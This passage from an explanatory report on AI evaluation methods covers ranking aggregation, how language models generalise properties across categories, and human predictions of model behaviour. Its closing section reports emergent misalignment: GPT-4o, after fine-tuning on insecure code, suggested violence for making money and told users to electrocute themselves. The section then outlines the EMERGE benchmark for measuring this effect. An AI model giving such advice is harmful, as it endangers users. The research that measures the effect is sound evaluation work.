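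The strength of the shared factor also depends on how finely researchers divide the results. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compares 16 AI agent systems, one factor explains 67.1% of the variation between whole benchmarks but only 32.0% between individual tasks. Averaging many tasks into one score removes both random error and real differences between tasks. An evaluator who saw only benchmark scores could conclude that a few categories were enough to predict the rest, but then predict single tasks poorly.

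The same work found that, for 37 of 54 benchmarks, results on a task were better predicted from other tasks in the same benchmark than from other benchmarks. For the remaining 17, results from other benchmarks gave better predictions.

A general factor may be even less useful for predicting an undesirable behaviour. An evaluator who knows that Model A is stronger than Model B still knows little about whether Model A agrees with mistakes in legal advice. To predict this with a latent-factor model, the evaluator would need results for the behaviour from many models, including some results in legal advice.

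### Combining rankings from diverse categories

Diverse categories can make a ranking less stable. Zhang and Hardt (2024) analysed this trade-off by treating each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the models. The more these rankings differ, the more the combined ranking depends on the rule used to combine them and on which other models are in the comparison.

Models A and B from the running example show how this happens. Each has the lower rate in three of the six categories, so if the evaluator ranks them in each category and averages the ranks, they tie at 1.5. Now suppose the evaluator adds a third model to the comparison:

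| Third model's rates | A's average rank | B's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 40% in advice, 5% in coding, 9% in poetry | 1.5 | 2 |
| 15% in advice, 20% in coding and poetry | 2 | 1.5 |

The first addition puts A ahead and the second puts B ahead, although neither model's answers have changed. The third model affects the result by coming between A and B in some categories. If B had the lower rate in every category, no third model could put A ahead.

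Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting, shows that this is a general problem. Suppose at least two voters rank at least three models, and a rule must turn every possible set of votes into a consistent ranking. The rule must also follow any unanimous preference and order each pair of models using only the votes on that pair. The only rules that meet these conditions let a single voter decide the whole ranking.

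Gordienko and colleagues reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of votes. They prove that majority voting between each pair of models gives a consistent ranking if the votes have one of several structures. One such structure is *single-peaked* votes, where the evaluator can arrange the models along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each voter ranks models lower the further they are from its top choice on either side. This result requires an odd number of voters.

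The voters in their study are different measures of performance on one task, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, rather than the tasks themselves. The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures from published MMLU results. The votes were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 40.9% of the combinations. This share was 99.0% when all the measures were versions of accuracy and 33.1% when speed or length was included.

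So the conditions for a stable ranking hold most often when the voters measure nearly the same thing. This shows that a consistent combined ranking is possible, but diversity and stability are still in tension. The conditions are stricter than necessary. In another collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets met one of them, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking.

An evaluator could apply the same check by treating the test categories as voters. For two models, reporting the difference between them in each category is simpler. Averaging the rates instead of the ranks would also stop a third model from changing their order, but the result would depend on the weight of each category.

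## How language models carry a property from one category to another

Most estimates for untested categories assume that similar categories will give similar results. Psychologists have decades of evidence that people expect similar animals to share properties. The evidence about language models is newer and comes from two kinds of experiment. Some researchers give a model arguments like the ones about robins and sparrows and record which it rates as stronger. Others train a model on a fact about one thing and check whether it applies the fact to related things.

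A model may rate arguments about robins as people do simply because its training text contains a lot about birds. Those ratings wouldn't show that the model's own behaviour spreads between similar categories. The training experiments come closer to testing that. This difference matters to an evaluator who has found a behaviour in medical advice and expects it in nutrition advice.

### Judging arguments about animals and vehicles

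*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* compared people with GPT-3.5 and the first version of GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The researchers wrote 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles to test 11 of the 13 regularities that Osherson and colleagues had described. Where they could, they chose pairs whose arguments the similarity-coverage model rated as very different in strength. They asked 110 people and both models which argument in a pair was stronger.

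GPT-3.5 did badly, and its choices often depended on the order of the two arguments. GPT-4 did much better. For most of the regularities, the table gives the number of groups (mammals, birds and vehicles) in which people or GPT-4 clearly preferred the argument that should be stronger. "Reversed" means they clearly preferred the other argument.

| Which argument should be stronger | People | GPT-4 |
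|---|---|---|
| The one with the more similar premise | 3 | 3 |
| The one with the more typical premise | 3 | 3 |
| The one with the narrower conclusion | 3 | 3 |
| The one with an extra premise from the same group (broad conclusion) | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with a narrow conclusion | 1 | 3 |
| The one with diverse premises (broad conclusion) | 0, 1 reversed | 2 |
| The same, with a narrow conclusion | 0, 1 reversed | 0 |
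| The one *without* an extra premise from another group (broad conclusion) | 3 | 2 |
| The same, with a narrow conclusion | 2 | 0, 3 reversed |

The clearest mismatch is in the last row, premise non-monotonicity, where adding orangutans weakened the argument from flies to bees. GPT-4 preferred the longer argument in all three groups, and its written reasoning often cited the number of examples. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 did not account for why someone would have chosen those premises. But GPT-4's answer is not obviously worse than people's, and the researchers accept that a model might differ from people by making fewer errors.

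The diversity results are harder to interpret because the people in this study showed no diversity effect for GPT-4 to match. The researchers suspect that the mixture of birds, mammals and vehicles made the differences within any one pair seem small. GPT-4 did favour diverse premises for conclusions about all mammals and all birds, but not for conclusions about a single animal. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the effect. Whether current models show the effect seems to be an open question, since later work has concentrated on other aspects of induction.

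In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 arguments one at a time. When the conclusion was about a single kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted people's ratings almost as well as the similarity-coverage model did when given human similarity ratings. But GPT-4's ratings of one-premise arguments about all mammals were unrelated to people's. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts.

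They also put GPT-4's similarity ratings into the similarity-coverage formula. For narrow conclusions, the formula predicted people's ratings better than GPT-4's direct answers did in three of six sets of arguments, and worse in two. An evaluator who wants a model's help choosing test categories could therefore reasonably ask it for a table of similarity ratings and calculate coverage from that, instead of asking which set looks most convincing.

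### Category membership and similarity

A model told that dogs have a property could infer that corgis have it too, either from a stored hierarchy ("a corgi is a dog") or from how similar corgis and dogs are. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate the two. They told four small models that a category such as dogs was "daxable", an invented word, and asked whether something else was daxable too. Half of the roughly 4,000 questions were about a member of the category. The rest were about a non-member, which could be similar to the category (bees for birds) or quite unlike it (cabinets).

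The models favoured the correct answer on 79% to 90% of the questions, so category membership mattered. But the probability of a "yes" also rose with similarity. The correlation was .59 to .68 when the researchers measured similarity from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, and .26 to .42 when they measured it from text. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the measure based on people's choices placed "bird" at the average position of all the birds, which automatically puts members close to their category.

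Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the internal activity that a model uses to determine whether one thing is a kind of another. They replaced it with activity from a different question and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. With the human-based measure and a balanced set of questions, the best replacements worked 80% to 85% of the time. When membership and similarity conflicted, they worked only 63% to 67% of the time. The models therefore don't seem to store a clean hierarchy separate from similarity.

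All these questions start from a general category, so the conclusion follows logically whenever the other thing is a member of it. Evaluators have to infer from some specific categories to others, where the conclusion never follows logically.

How closely language models resemble people in generalising from examples seems to depend on the task. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found in four experiments that language models fitted people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models of the task. Bazigaran and Sohn, in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested the number game, where a player sees some numbers that fit a hidden concept and judges which others fit. They found that a Bayesian model captured people's behaviour better than the language models did. The language models relied more on mathematical rules than people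 did and needed more examples, whereas people could generalise from one.

### Teaching a model an invented family tree

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether a fact spreads along categories during training. Real animals are unsuitable for this because nobody can be sure what a model has already read about them. The researchers therefore invented eight entities and gave them made-up properties, as in "bisder gruffles deakly". They arranged the entities in a tree with two halves of four, and divided each half into two pairs. Entities that were closer in the tree had more properties in common:

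| Position relative to a given entity | Number of entities | Shared properties, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair | 1 | 6 |
| Same half, other pair | 2 | 4 |
| Other half | 4 | 2 |

The training text never mentioned these groups. A model could work them out only from which entities shared which properties. The experiment had four steps:

1. Take a partly trained model from one of two open families, Pythia or OLMo 2, and continue its ordinary training.
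2. For 5,000 training steps, mix in sentences about the invented entities. These made up about 2% to 4% of the text.
3. Include one extra property, the *probe*, for a single entity. The other member of its pair is the *target*. Give each of the six remaining entities a *control* property of its own.
4. Measure how probable the model makes the probe and the controls when they follow the target's name.

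The training text never linked the target to the probe or to any of the controls. If the model still makes the probe more probable than the controls, the property has spread within the pair. The researchers call the difference the *induction advantage*:

induction advantage = the average, over sentence templates, of [log p(probe | target) − the average of log p(control | target) over the six controls]

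Suppose the model gives the probe a probability of 6% after the target's name and each control a probability of 2%. The advantage is the natural logarithm of 6/2, or about 1.1. An advantage of 0 would mean the pairs made no difference. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) had earlier used the probability of a conclusion to measure argument strength, but it gave the premise in the prompt instead of teaching it through training.

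The property spread along the tree. In both model families, the probe became more probable for the target than the controls did, though less probable than for the entity that had it in the training text. Ten of the 12 test sentence templates did not appear in training, so the models had not just memorised a form of words. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, which shows that the models had learned the pairs from the overlap in properties.

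The formula averages all six controls, two from the target's half of the tree and four from the other half. It therefore shows that a property spreads more within a pair than beyond it, but not whether the spread falls off gradually with distance. Knowing this would also help an evaluator who has a table of similarities from .1 to .8.

The models' internal activations also reflected the tree. Entities with more shared properties produced more similar activations, and an algorithm that clustered the entities by their activations recovered the whole tree for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The match was nearly perfect for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Neither model's activations had matched the tree before training on the invented text. The algorithm always produces a tree of this shape, so only the grouping of the entities came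 from the activations. However, eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by chance.

This gives some support to measuring the similarity of test categories from activations. But Sobotka and colleagues did not check whether properties spread most between the entities with the most similar activations, which an evaluator using that method would need to know.

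### What changes the spread

Models trained on more ordinary text before the experiment generally showed a larger induction advantage. Training on general text evidently helps a model use new categories.

With the same amount of invented text, larger models showed a smaller advantage. The researchers tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion. They suggest that a large model can memorise each fact quickly, which makes it less necessary to summarise the facts as categories. The larger Pythia models did memorise faster, and their advantage early in training was smaller.

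That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that large models generalise less in practice. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and Sobotka and colleagues note that a larger model might form the categories after more exposure. Each model also kept the learning rate from its original training, so size may not have been the only difference. For evaluators, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that a behaviour will spread as far in a large model as it does in a small one.

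Once the researchers stopped adding the invented sentences to the training text, the models lost both the facts and the advantage within a few hundred steps of ordinary training.

The researchers also trained models on one tree and then on a conflicting tree that paired the same entities differently. The old grouping gradually faded, and the models learned the new one less well than models that had not been trained on the first. The fading alone is weak evidence that the new tree displaced the old, since a tree also fades when nothing replaces it. The weaker learning is more informative because it suggests that some trace of the old grouping remained.

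A prompt could override the tree much faster than training could. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models with 1 billion parameters only on the shared properties, then introduced the probe and controls in the prompt. As before, the models applied the probe to the other member of the pair. But when the prompt contained repeated examples supporting a different grouping, the models began to follow that grouping.

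Together, these results suggest that a language model can have category structure that guides how a new fact spreads. But this structure comes from the model's training data, and further training or a prompt can change it. A similarity table that is accurate for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next. Even new standing instructions that treat medical and legal questions alike would be a reason to recheck the similarity of .5 between those categories.

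This experiment still differs greatly from a test of a chatbot. Sobotka and colleagues point out that their tree was small and perfectly regular, whereas real categories overlap and have exceptions. The invented sentences also appeared in every batch of training text, while a rare fact appears far less regularly in real data. The researchers had tried adding the sentences less often, but the models then failed to learn even the facts. The models also learned facts about particular entities, whereas agreeing with a user's mistake is a habit that could apply to any subject. Habits may spread across categories in a different pattern, or much further, as they do in emergent misalignment.

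### Languages as categories

In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) looked for a similar structure in a much less tidy set of categories, 38 Indo-European languages. They ran 12 older language models on 7,500 sentences in each language and measured how much each model's internal activity differed between each pair of languages. From these differences they built a tree of the languages for each model, then compared the trees with one based on a study of related words for 170 concepts.

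The trees broadly agreed. The one for XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, separated the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages from one another. Models also grouped Hindi with Urdu, although the two use different scripts. The models made some odd mistakes; several paired Greek with Welsh, for example. In the two Pythia models the researchers followed through training, the structure began to appear within the first 100 steps.

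Rakshit and colleagues then asked whether models with more accurate trees also did better on XNLI, a multilingual benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Across eight models, XNLI accuracy correlated at .81 and .79 with two measures of how well the tree matched overall. The correlation was only .38, and not statistically significant, for a stricter measure that requires exactly the right small groups. The researchers conclude that the broad families matter more than the exact nearest neighbours.

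With only eight models, that conclusion is tentative. The 95% interval for the correlation of .81 runs from about .2 to .97, so the data hardly distinguish it from .38. Alternatively, training on many languages could improve both the tree and the XNLI score without the tree causing the better score. The multilingual versions of two models did have more accurate trees than the mainly English versions with the same architecture.

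The comparison is also between models, whereas an evaluator usually wants to compare categories within one model, so it doesn't show that a model's results in Spanish are a better guide to its results in Portuguese than in Hindi. Rakshit and colleagues cite earlier work closer to this question, which found that training a model on a task in one language improved its performance in others, and that the gains were larger between languages with shared vocabulary and similar structure.

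### How the training text states a property

Even within one category, a model should not apply a property to every member in every situation. A red aeroplane is still fast, but one with a broken engine is not. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether models adjust to such details. For 199 pairs of categories and features, they compared the probability of a word such as "fast" with that of the model's most likely next word, then checked whether the gap changed as it should when the description changed. They tested ten Pythia models and two OLMo 3 models. The table gives the share of pairs that passed each check, where guessing would give 50%.

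| What should happen to "fast" | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| No more likely for red aeroplanes than for aeroplanes in general | 71% in the smallest Pythia model, 96% in two of the larger ones |
| More likely for aeroplanes with strong engines than for aeroplanes in general | 82% in the smallest Pythia model, about 50% in the largest models |
| Less likely for aeroplanes with broken engines than for red ones | 45% to 58% |
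| Less likely for slow aeroplanes than for ones with broken engines | 10% to 24% |

The high scores in the first row are limited evidence of generalisation, because a model could fail to generalise, making "fast" much less likely for red aeroplanes, and still pass. The very low scores in the last row may partly reflect word association, since "slow" could make its opposite "fast" more likely even when the sentence makes no sense. The second row is the most useful because it shows that larger models were not better at taking a relevant detail into account.

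Mun and colleagues also trained a model with 68 million parameters on simple children's stories, into which they inserted statements about two invented categories. In one version, every inserted statement repeated that the category had a certain feature. Other versions used individual members, exceptions, or situations that strengthened or weakened the link between category and feature. The model trained on a random mixture of all these passed 51% of the checks overall, compared with 47% for repetition alone and about 41% for exceptions alone.

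Repetition made the model especially rigid. It passed the check for irrelevant details 90% of the time, but the check for strengthening details only 3% of the time. Training on strengthening and weakening situations gave 35% and 62% on the same two checks. So the wording of the training text can affect how a property generalises even when the property stays the same. However, the mixture's overall advantage is small, and its margin of error covers only variation between saved versions of a model during training, not differences that might appear with other invented categories or another training run.

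This result is about diverse statements rather than diverse categories. It might give a developer training a model to correct users' medical mistakes a reason to vary the wording and context of the examples. It doesn't show whether adding Python examples would help the model correct users' legal mistakes too.

### Would diverse examples spread further?

*Latent Taxonomies* doesn't answer that question either, because its training text gave the probe property to only one entity. Researchers could test it with the same invented tree by giving the property to two entities, either close together or far apart in the tree.

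Theories of human induction make different predictions for such an experiment. Suppose the similarity between two entities is the share of the six properties they have in common. It is then 1 for entities in the same pair, .67 for entities in the same half but different pairs, and .33 for entities in different halves. For the Bayesian calculation, suppose the property belongs to one pair, one half or all eight entities, and that these hypotheses have equal priors.

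| Entities with the property in the training text | Coverage of all eight | Probability that all eight have it, under strong sampling |
|---|---|---|
| One | .58 | 14% |
| Both members of a pair | .58 | 3% |
| One from each half | .83 | 100% |

Both theories predict that two distant entities will support the broadest generalisation. They disagree about the effect of adding the second member of a pair. This leaves coverage unchanged, but it makes a broad conclusion less likely under strong sampling and makes no difference under weak sampling. A language model in training might follow either pattern or neither.

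The researchers would need to keep the total number of sentences about the property the same in each version, so that using two entities didn't also mean more training. They would also have to rule out proximity as a simpler explanation for any advantage of distant examples. When each half of the tree contains one example, most of the other entities are closer to an example than they would be if both examples came from the same pair, so even a property that spread only to near neighbours would reach more of the tree.

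A fairer comparison would use an entity that is equally close to its nearest example in both versions. If the examples are the two members of one pair, the other pair in that half of the tree has a similarity of .67 to both. If one example moves to the other half, the other pair still has a similarity of .67 to the example that stayed. If the property spread more strongly to the other pair in the second version, that would be evidence that diversity itself had helped.

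## How well human judgements of similarity predict a model's behaviour

An evaluator who picks "diverse" test categories by intuition assumes that categories that look different to people are also different for the model. If that is wrong, a test on medical advice and Python may cover much less of the model's behaviour than it seems to. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by asking people to predict what language models will do and by directly comparing human similarity judgements with machine measures of similarity. The results are mixed, and much of the evidence about language models comes from systems several generations old.

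### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people who have seen a model answer one question change their expectations about another. They call this the *human generalisation function*. It is a form of property induction in which the property is getting a question right. Each trial had three steps:

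1. A person read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly.
2. They saw a different question and the answer that a model had given to it.
3. They revised their estimate for the first question.

The questions came from the 57 subjects of MMLU and 22 BIG-bench Hard tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates and showed more of those. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

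People's inferences were fairly predictable. The best predictor was BERT, a small, older language model, which the researchers trained on the examples. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A predictor given only whether the model had answered correctly scored 60%, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task scored 69%. So people consider more than whether questions come from the same task when they decide which ones are related.

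But people's inferences about the models were often wrong. People who saw Llama 2 70B track the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it didn't. In another case, the model answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but then misjudged which of two simple actions was wrong.

The researchers compared eight models by scoring how well BERT's estimates of people's beliefs matched each model's results. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score (.569, against .466 to .528 for the others). When trusting a wrong answer carried a very heavy penalty, it had the worst score. The researchers conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence. That is plausible, but under the heavy penalty the scores ranged only from .379 to .392, based on 500 sampled pairs. People also have more reason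 to trust a model that gets more questions right, so they would place more confidence in its remaining errors even if they judged perfectly which questions were related.

A smaller experiment compared predictions about models with predictions about other people. It used only school chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and respondents didn't know whether a person or an AI system had given each answer. Across 585 pairs of questions, respondents' confidence predicted other people's answers better than it predicted the models' answers. This suggests that people's sense of which questions go together comes from experience with people, although the human answers came from only 15 people.

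### Expecting a model to find the same things hard

People also expect a model to do worse on tasks that humans find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. They measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions by the share of people who got each one wrong, then gave the same questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the questions people found hard as on those they found easy. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

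The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results, however, expected it to do worse on harder questions. Their average prediction fell from around 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. They also raised their expectations more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, and lowered them more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one. This would be sensible if the questions that are hard for people were also hard for the model.

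Dreyfuss and Raux found a comparable effect for similarity in an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed parents and expectant parents real cases in which Dewey had misunderstood a question. Some saw errors that a person might reasonably make, like explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw stranger errors, like answering the same question with a brand of baby food. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless, but 39% of those who saw the stranger errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot at the end, compared with 49% of the others. An evaluator could make the same mistake by treating one bizarre answer about nutrition as a sign that the model will fail everywhere.

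The way researchers present a model can affect how well people predict its behaviour. In another of their experiments, people decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI system, and saw the result each time. Humans did better on the easy problems and the AI did better on the hard ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but evaluators could easily apply the idea by removing humanlike details from the transcripts they read before choosing categories.

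Later work has found projection in other settings. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites one study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and another in which human predictions became less reliable as AI systems became more capable.

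People may also overestimate how strongly a model's abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. The same assumption can cause errors in more formal forecasts. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy from benchmark descriptions, and traced 22% of them to the assumption that a model's general capabilities carry over equally well to different tasks. Someone who believes this will think two or three test categories are enough.

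Human judgements of difficulty are sometimes useful, however. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments. Their accuracy followed people's ratings of how difficult and feasible each prediction was more closely than it followed the models' own ratings. The value of human judgement therefore seems to depend on the task, so an evaluator has to check it for the behaviour they are studying.

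### Human and machine similarity in images

The most direct comparisons of human and machine similarity use pictures. A vision model embeds images so that similar ones lie close together (Google DeepMind, 2025), and researchers can compare the distances between images with people's judgements of their similarity.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) showed people and models three images at a time and recorded which one they treated as the odd one out. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would give 33% agreement. "After training" refers to further training on human-like similarity judgements.

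| Images compared | Models before training | Agreement among people | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | 89% | up to 93% |

(Models can score above the agreement among people because the majority's choice is steadier than any one person's.)

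Before the extra training, many of the models could separate one category from another about as well as people. They were much worse at capturing how very different categories relate to each other. One model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. An evaluator choosing diverse test categories has to make the same kind of comparison, such as whether poetry is further from legal advice than from Python. Two of Google's Gemini models, which handle both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models, or only slightly better. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have the same weakness with text, but they tested only images.

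For the extra training, the researchers fitted one model to a small set of human judgements, then used it to label a much larger set of images for the others. The retrained models usually generalised better. With only one labelled example of each class, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. They also did better when the test images came from different subgroups of a category than the training images. So human similarity judgements contain information that helps models generalise, but many models don't use it unless they are trained to.

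### What similarity leaves out

Even an accurate measure of similarity may not predict how far people or machines generalise. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalysed Lewis and Frank's experiments, where 520 adults decided which pictures a new word applied to. The paper is a single-author preprint, and several of its analyses are exploratory.

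Vera used eight trained vision models to measure the distance from each picture to the average of the examples. Among pictures of the same general kind as the examples, such as other animals, people were less likely to choose those farther from that average. This held for all eight models, but also for an untrained network, so the relationship doesn't depend entirely on what the models had learned. When the analysis let the effect of distance vary between pictures, the effect was clear for only five of the eight models.

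Distance did not explain how the examples people saw affected their answers. The table shows how often people extended the word to other members of the broad category, such as a turtle when the examples were animals, and how far those pictures were from the examples on average, according to one of the models.

| Examples | Average distance | Extended the word |
|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian | .880 | 2.6% |
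| Three Dalmatians | .892 | 1.1% |
| Three different dogs | .861 | 1.8% |
| Three different animals | .845 | 77.5% |

(The experiments also used vegetables and vehicles.)

The pictures were only slightly closer to three different animals than to three Dalmatians, but people were about 70 times more likely to choose them after seeing the different animals. Neither the distance to the nearest example nor the average distance to all three explained this difference. The Bayesian account explains it easily, since three different animals rule out the meaning "dog". Vera didn't test formulas that account for how spread out the examples are, so the models' similarity spaces may still contain the information needed. But an evaluator who predicts each untested category from its nearest tested one will miss any effect of the tested set as a whole.

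The models also differed from each other, which is another reason not to reuse one model's similarity table for a different model. Two of them, given the three varied examples and the same rule for accepting pictures, each extended the words to 10 of 12 pictures from the right broad categories, but they made the same decision on only eight of the 12. One never extended a word to a picture from another category, while the other did so in 20 of 48 cases.

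The part of the study closest to the evaluator's assumption was inconclusive. Vera built simple learners on top of the vision models and taught them words that each covered two categories, such as frogs and trucks. Vera then tested whether human similarity ratings could predict the learners' accuracy on each word. In one set of ratings, the distance between the two categories correlated at −.10 with accuracy across 61 pairs, and in another it correlated at −.41 across 32 pairs. The second result is in the expected direction, but it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The same human ratings had correlated at about .5 with distances in the vision model these learners used, so moderate agreement about similarity doesn't guarantee good predictions of behaviour.

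### When findings about people can apply to a model's categories

An evaluator can still use human categories, and the research on how people generalise from them, if four conditions hold. The most important is that human similarity ratings predict the model's behaviour in held-out categories. The evaluator should collect the ratings before testing the model, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results, and then run the leave-one-category-out check. To see whether the ratings improved the predictions, they can shuffle the model's results among the categories, repeat the check and compare.

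For Model A, the similarity table gave an average error of 5.3 percentage points in this check. The six rates can be arranged in 720 ways, and only 20 of these would give an error this small. This is fairly good evidence that the table helps, but only with nearby categories.

Categories that seem sensible to people can fail to predict a model's behaviour. *CogBattery* (2026) gave language models 13 kinds of psychological test, which its creators sorted into five groups, such as working memory. These groups predicted the scores of new model families no better than random groups of the same size. By contrast, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model to language models' decisions in two domains and used it to predict their decisions in a third. It explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation for the most capable models, but less for weaker ones. This shows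 that behaviour can carry over to a new domain. However, the predictions were based on the models' own decisions, so they don't show that people could have seen the connection.

The check has to measure the behaviour being studied. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied greatly even among prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that knowledge of the subject didn't explain the differences. A similarity table that predicts accuracy may therefore fail to predict agreement with users' mistakes. The test items should also be new. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out that a model may match people on an experiment because the experiment was in its training data, which makes it harder to predict whether the model will match people on related experiments.

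The second condition is that the behaviour follows the categories. Fishermen expected a disease to spread along the food chain, and a model's behaviour may likewise depend on something other than subject, such as wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that similarity between the pieces of text a model processes predicted its generalisation better than human ideas of meaning did. But in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), models' generalisations depended more heavily on meaning than people's did. People readily extended an invented verb between active and passive sentences without attaching any meaning to it. An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction, such as always giving more weight to wording.

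To check this condition, the evaluator can write two variants of each item in a small sample. The first changes the subject, for instance from a mistake about a drug to a mistake about a contract, but keeps the wording as far as possible. The second keeps the mistake but rewords the request. If the model agrees with 30% of the original mistakes, 27% after the change of subject and 8% after the rewording, its behaviour depends much more on wording than on subject, and the evaluator should define the test categories by how users phrase their requests.

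The evaluator also needs to define the population the categories belong to. People in the word-learning experiments did this without instructions. In 600 sessions, they applied the new word to a picture of a turtle 431 times after seeing varied animals and only once after seeing varied vehicles. One of the vision models extended the word to the turtle after either set. Evaluators can't assume that people will agree as closely on what counts as "advice".

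An evaluator can check whether the population is clearly defined by having two people independently sort 100 randomly chosen requests into the categories or out of the population. The evaluator then selects the test set twice, once with the disputed requests and once without them. If the sorters in the running example disagreed about whether poetry belonged in the population, the greedy algorithm would choose poetry as its third category in one case and legal advice in the other. The definition would then be too vague to support a choice of test set.

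Finally, the evaluator has to know how the examples were chosen, since three Dalmatians suggest a narrow meaning only if other animals could have appeared. To check their own selection, the evaluator can give the written selection rule and the full list of categories to a colleague who hasn't seen any results. If the colleague picks a different set, either the rule is incomplete or something else, such as a pilot run, influenced the choice. For a random draw, the colleague also needs the random seed, which should reproduce the same set.

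## Measuring how far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads

Emergent misalignment is a good test case for these methods because the finding concerns how broadly a behaviour spreads. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o misbehaved on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. For example, it suggested violence as a quick way to make money and told users to electrocute themselves. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice, and in several families of models. The effect clearly exists, but estimates of its extent depend heavily on how researchers measure it.

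### Eight questions or forty-eight

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 pre-registered questions. If every question counted equally, the rate over all 56 would be 8%.

The choice of questions alone changed the rate by a factor of more than three. Selecting questions that had already drawn bad answers would produce a gap like this, and so would choosing more provocative ones. The eight questions are enough to show that the behaviour exists outside programming. The 48 pre-registered questions are better evidence of how common it is, since nobody could have picked them for their results. But they aren't a random sample of what users ask, so 6% isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

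Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on nearly identical insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared. The subject of the training data therefore can't explain the spread, and they suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters. Nadaf tried the same comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but the judged answers did not show this drop. Models trained on the educational version misbehaved in 4.5% to 8.0% of answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on the plain version.

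### How EMERGE measures the spread

Many later studies kept the original approach of asking a few open-ended questions and reporting a single rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) propose replacing this approach with a benchmark called EMERGE. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, both the question and the bad content fall outside the training domain, and it isn't just a loss of ability.

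The benchmark has 3,202 items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN), other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on a dataset that is known to cause the effect. The study used eight open models and 13 datasets, which gives 104 fine-tunes.
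2. Remove every test item that shares a subject with the training data. A request for malware, for instance, doesn't count against a model trained on insecure code.
3. Collect ten answers to each remaining item, from the model before fine-tuning and from the model after it.
4. Have two judge models score each answer from 0 to 100 for the behaviour and for coherence. Discard incoherent answers, and count an answer as misaligned if its behaviour score is below 30.
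5. Calculate how far the rate of each behaviour moved towards its maximum.

The formula for the last step is:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

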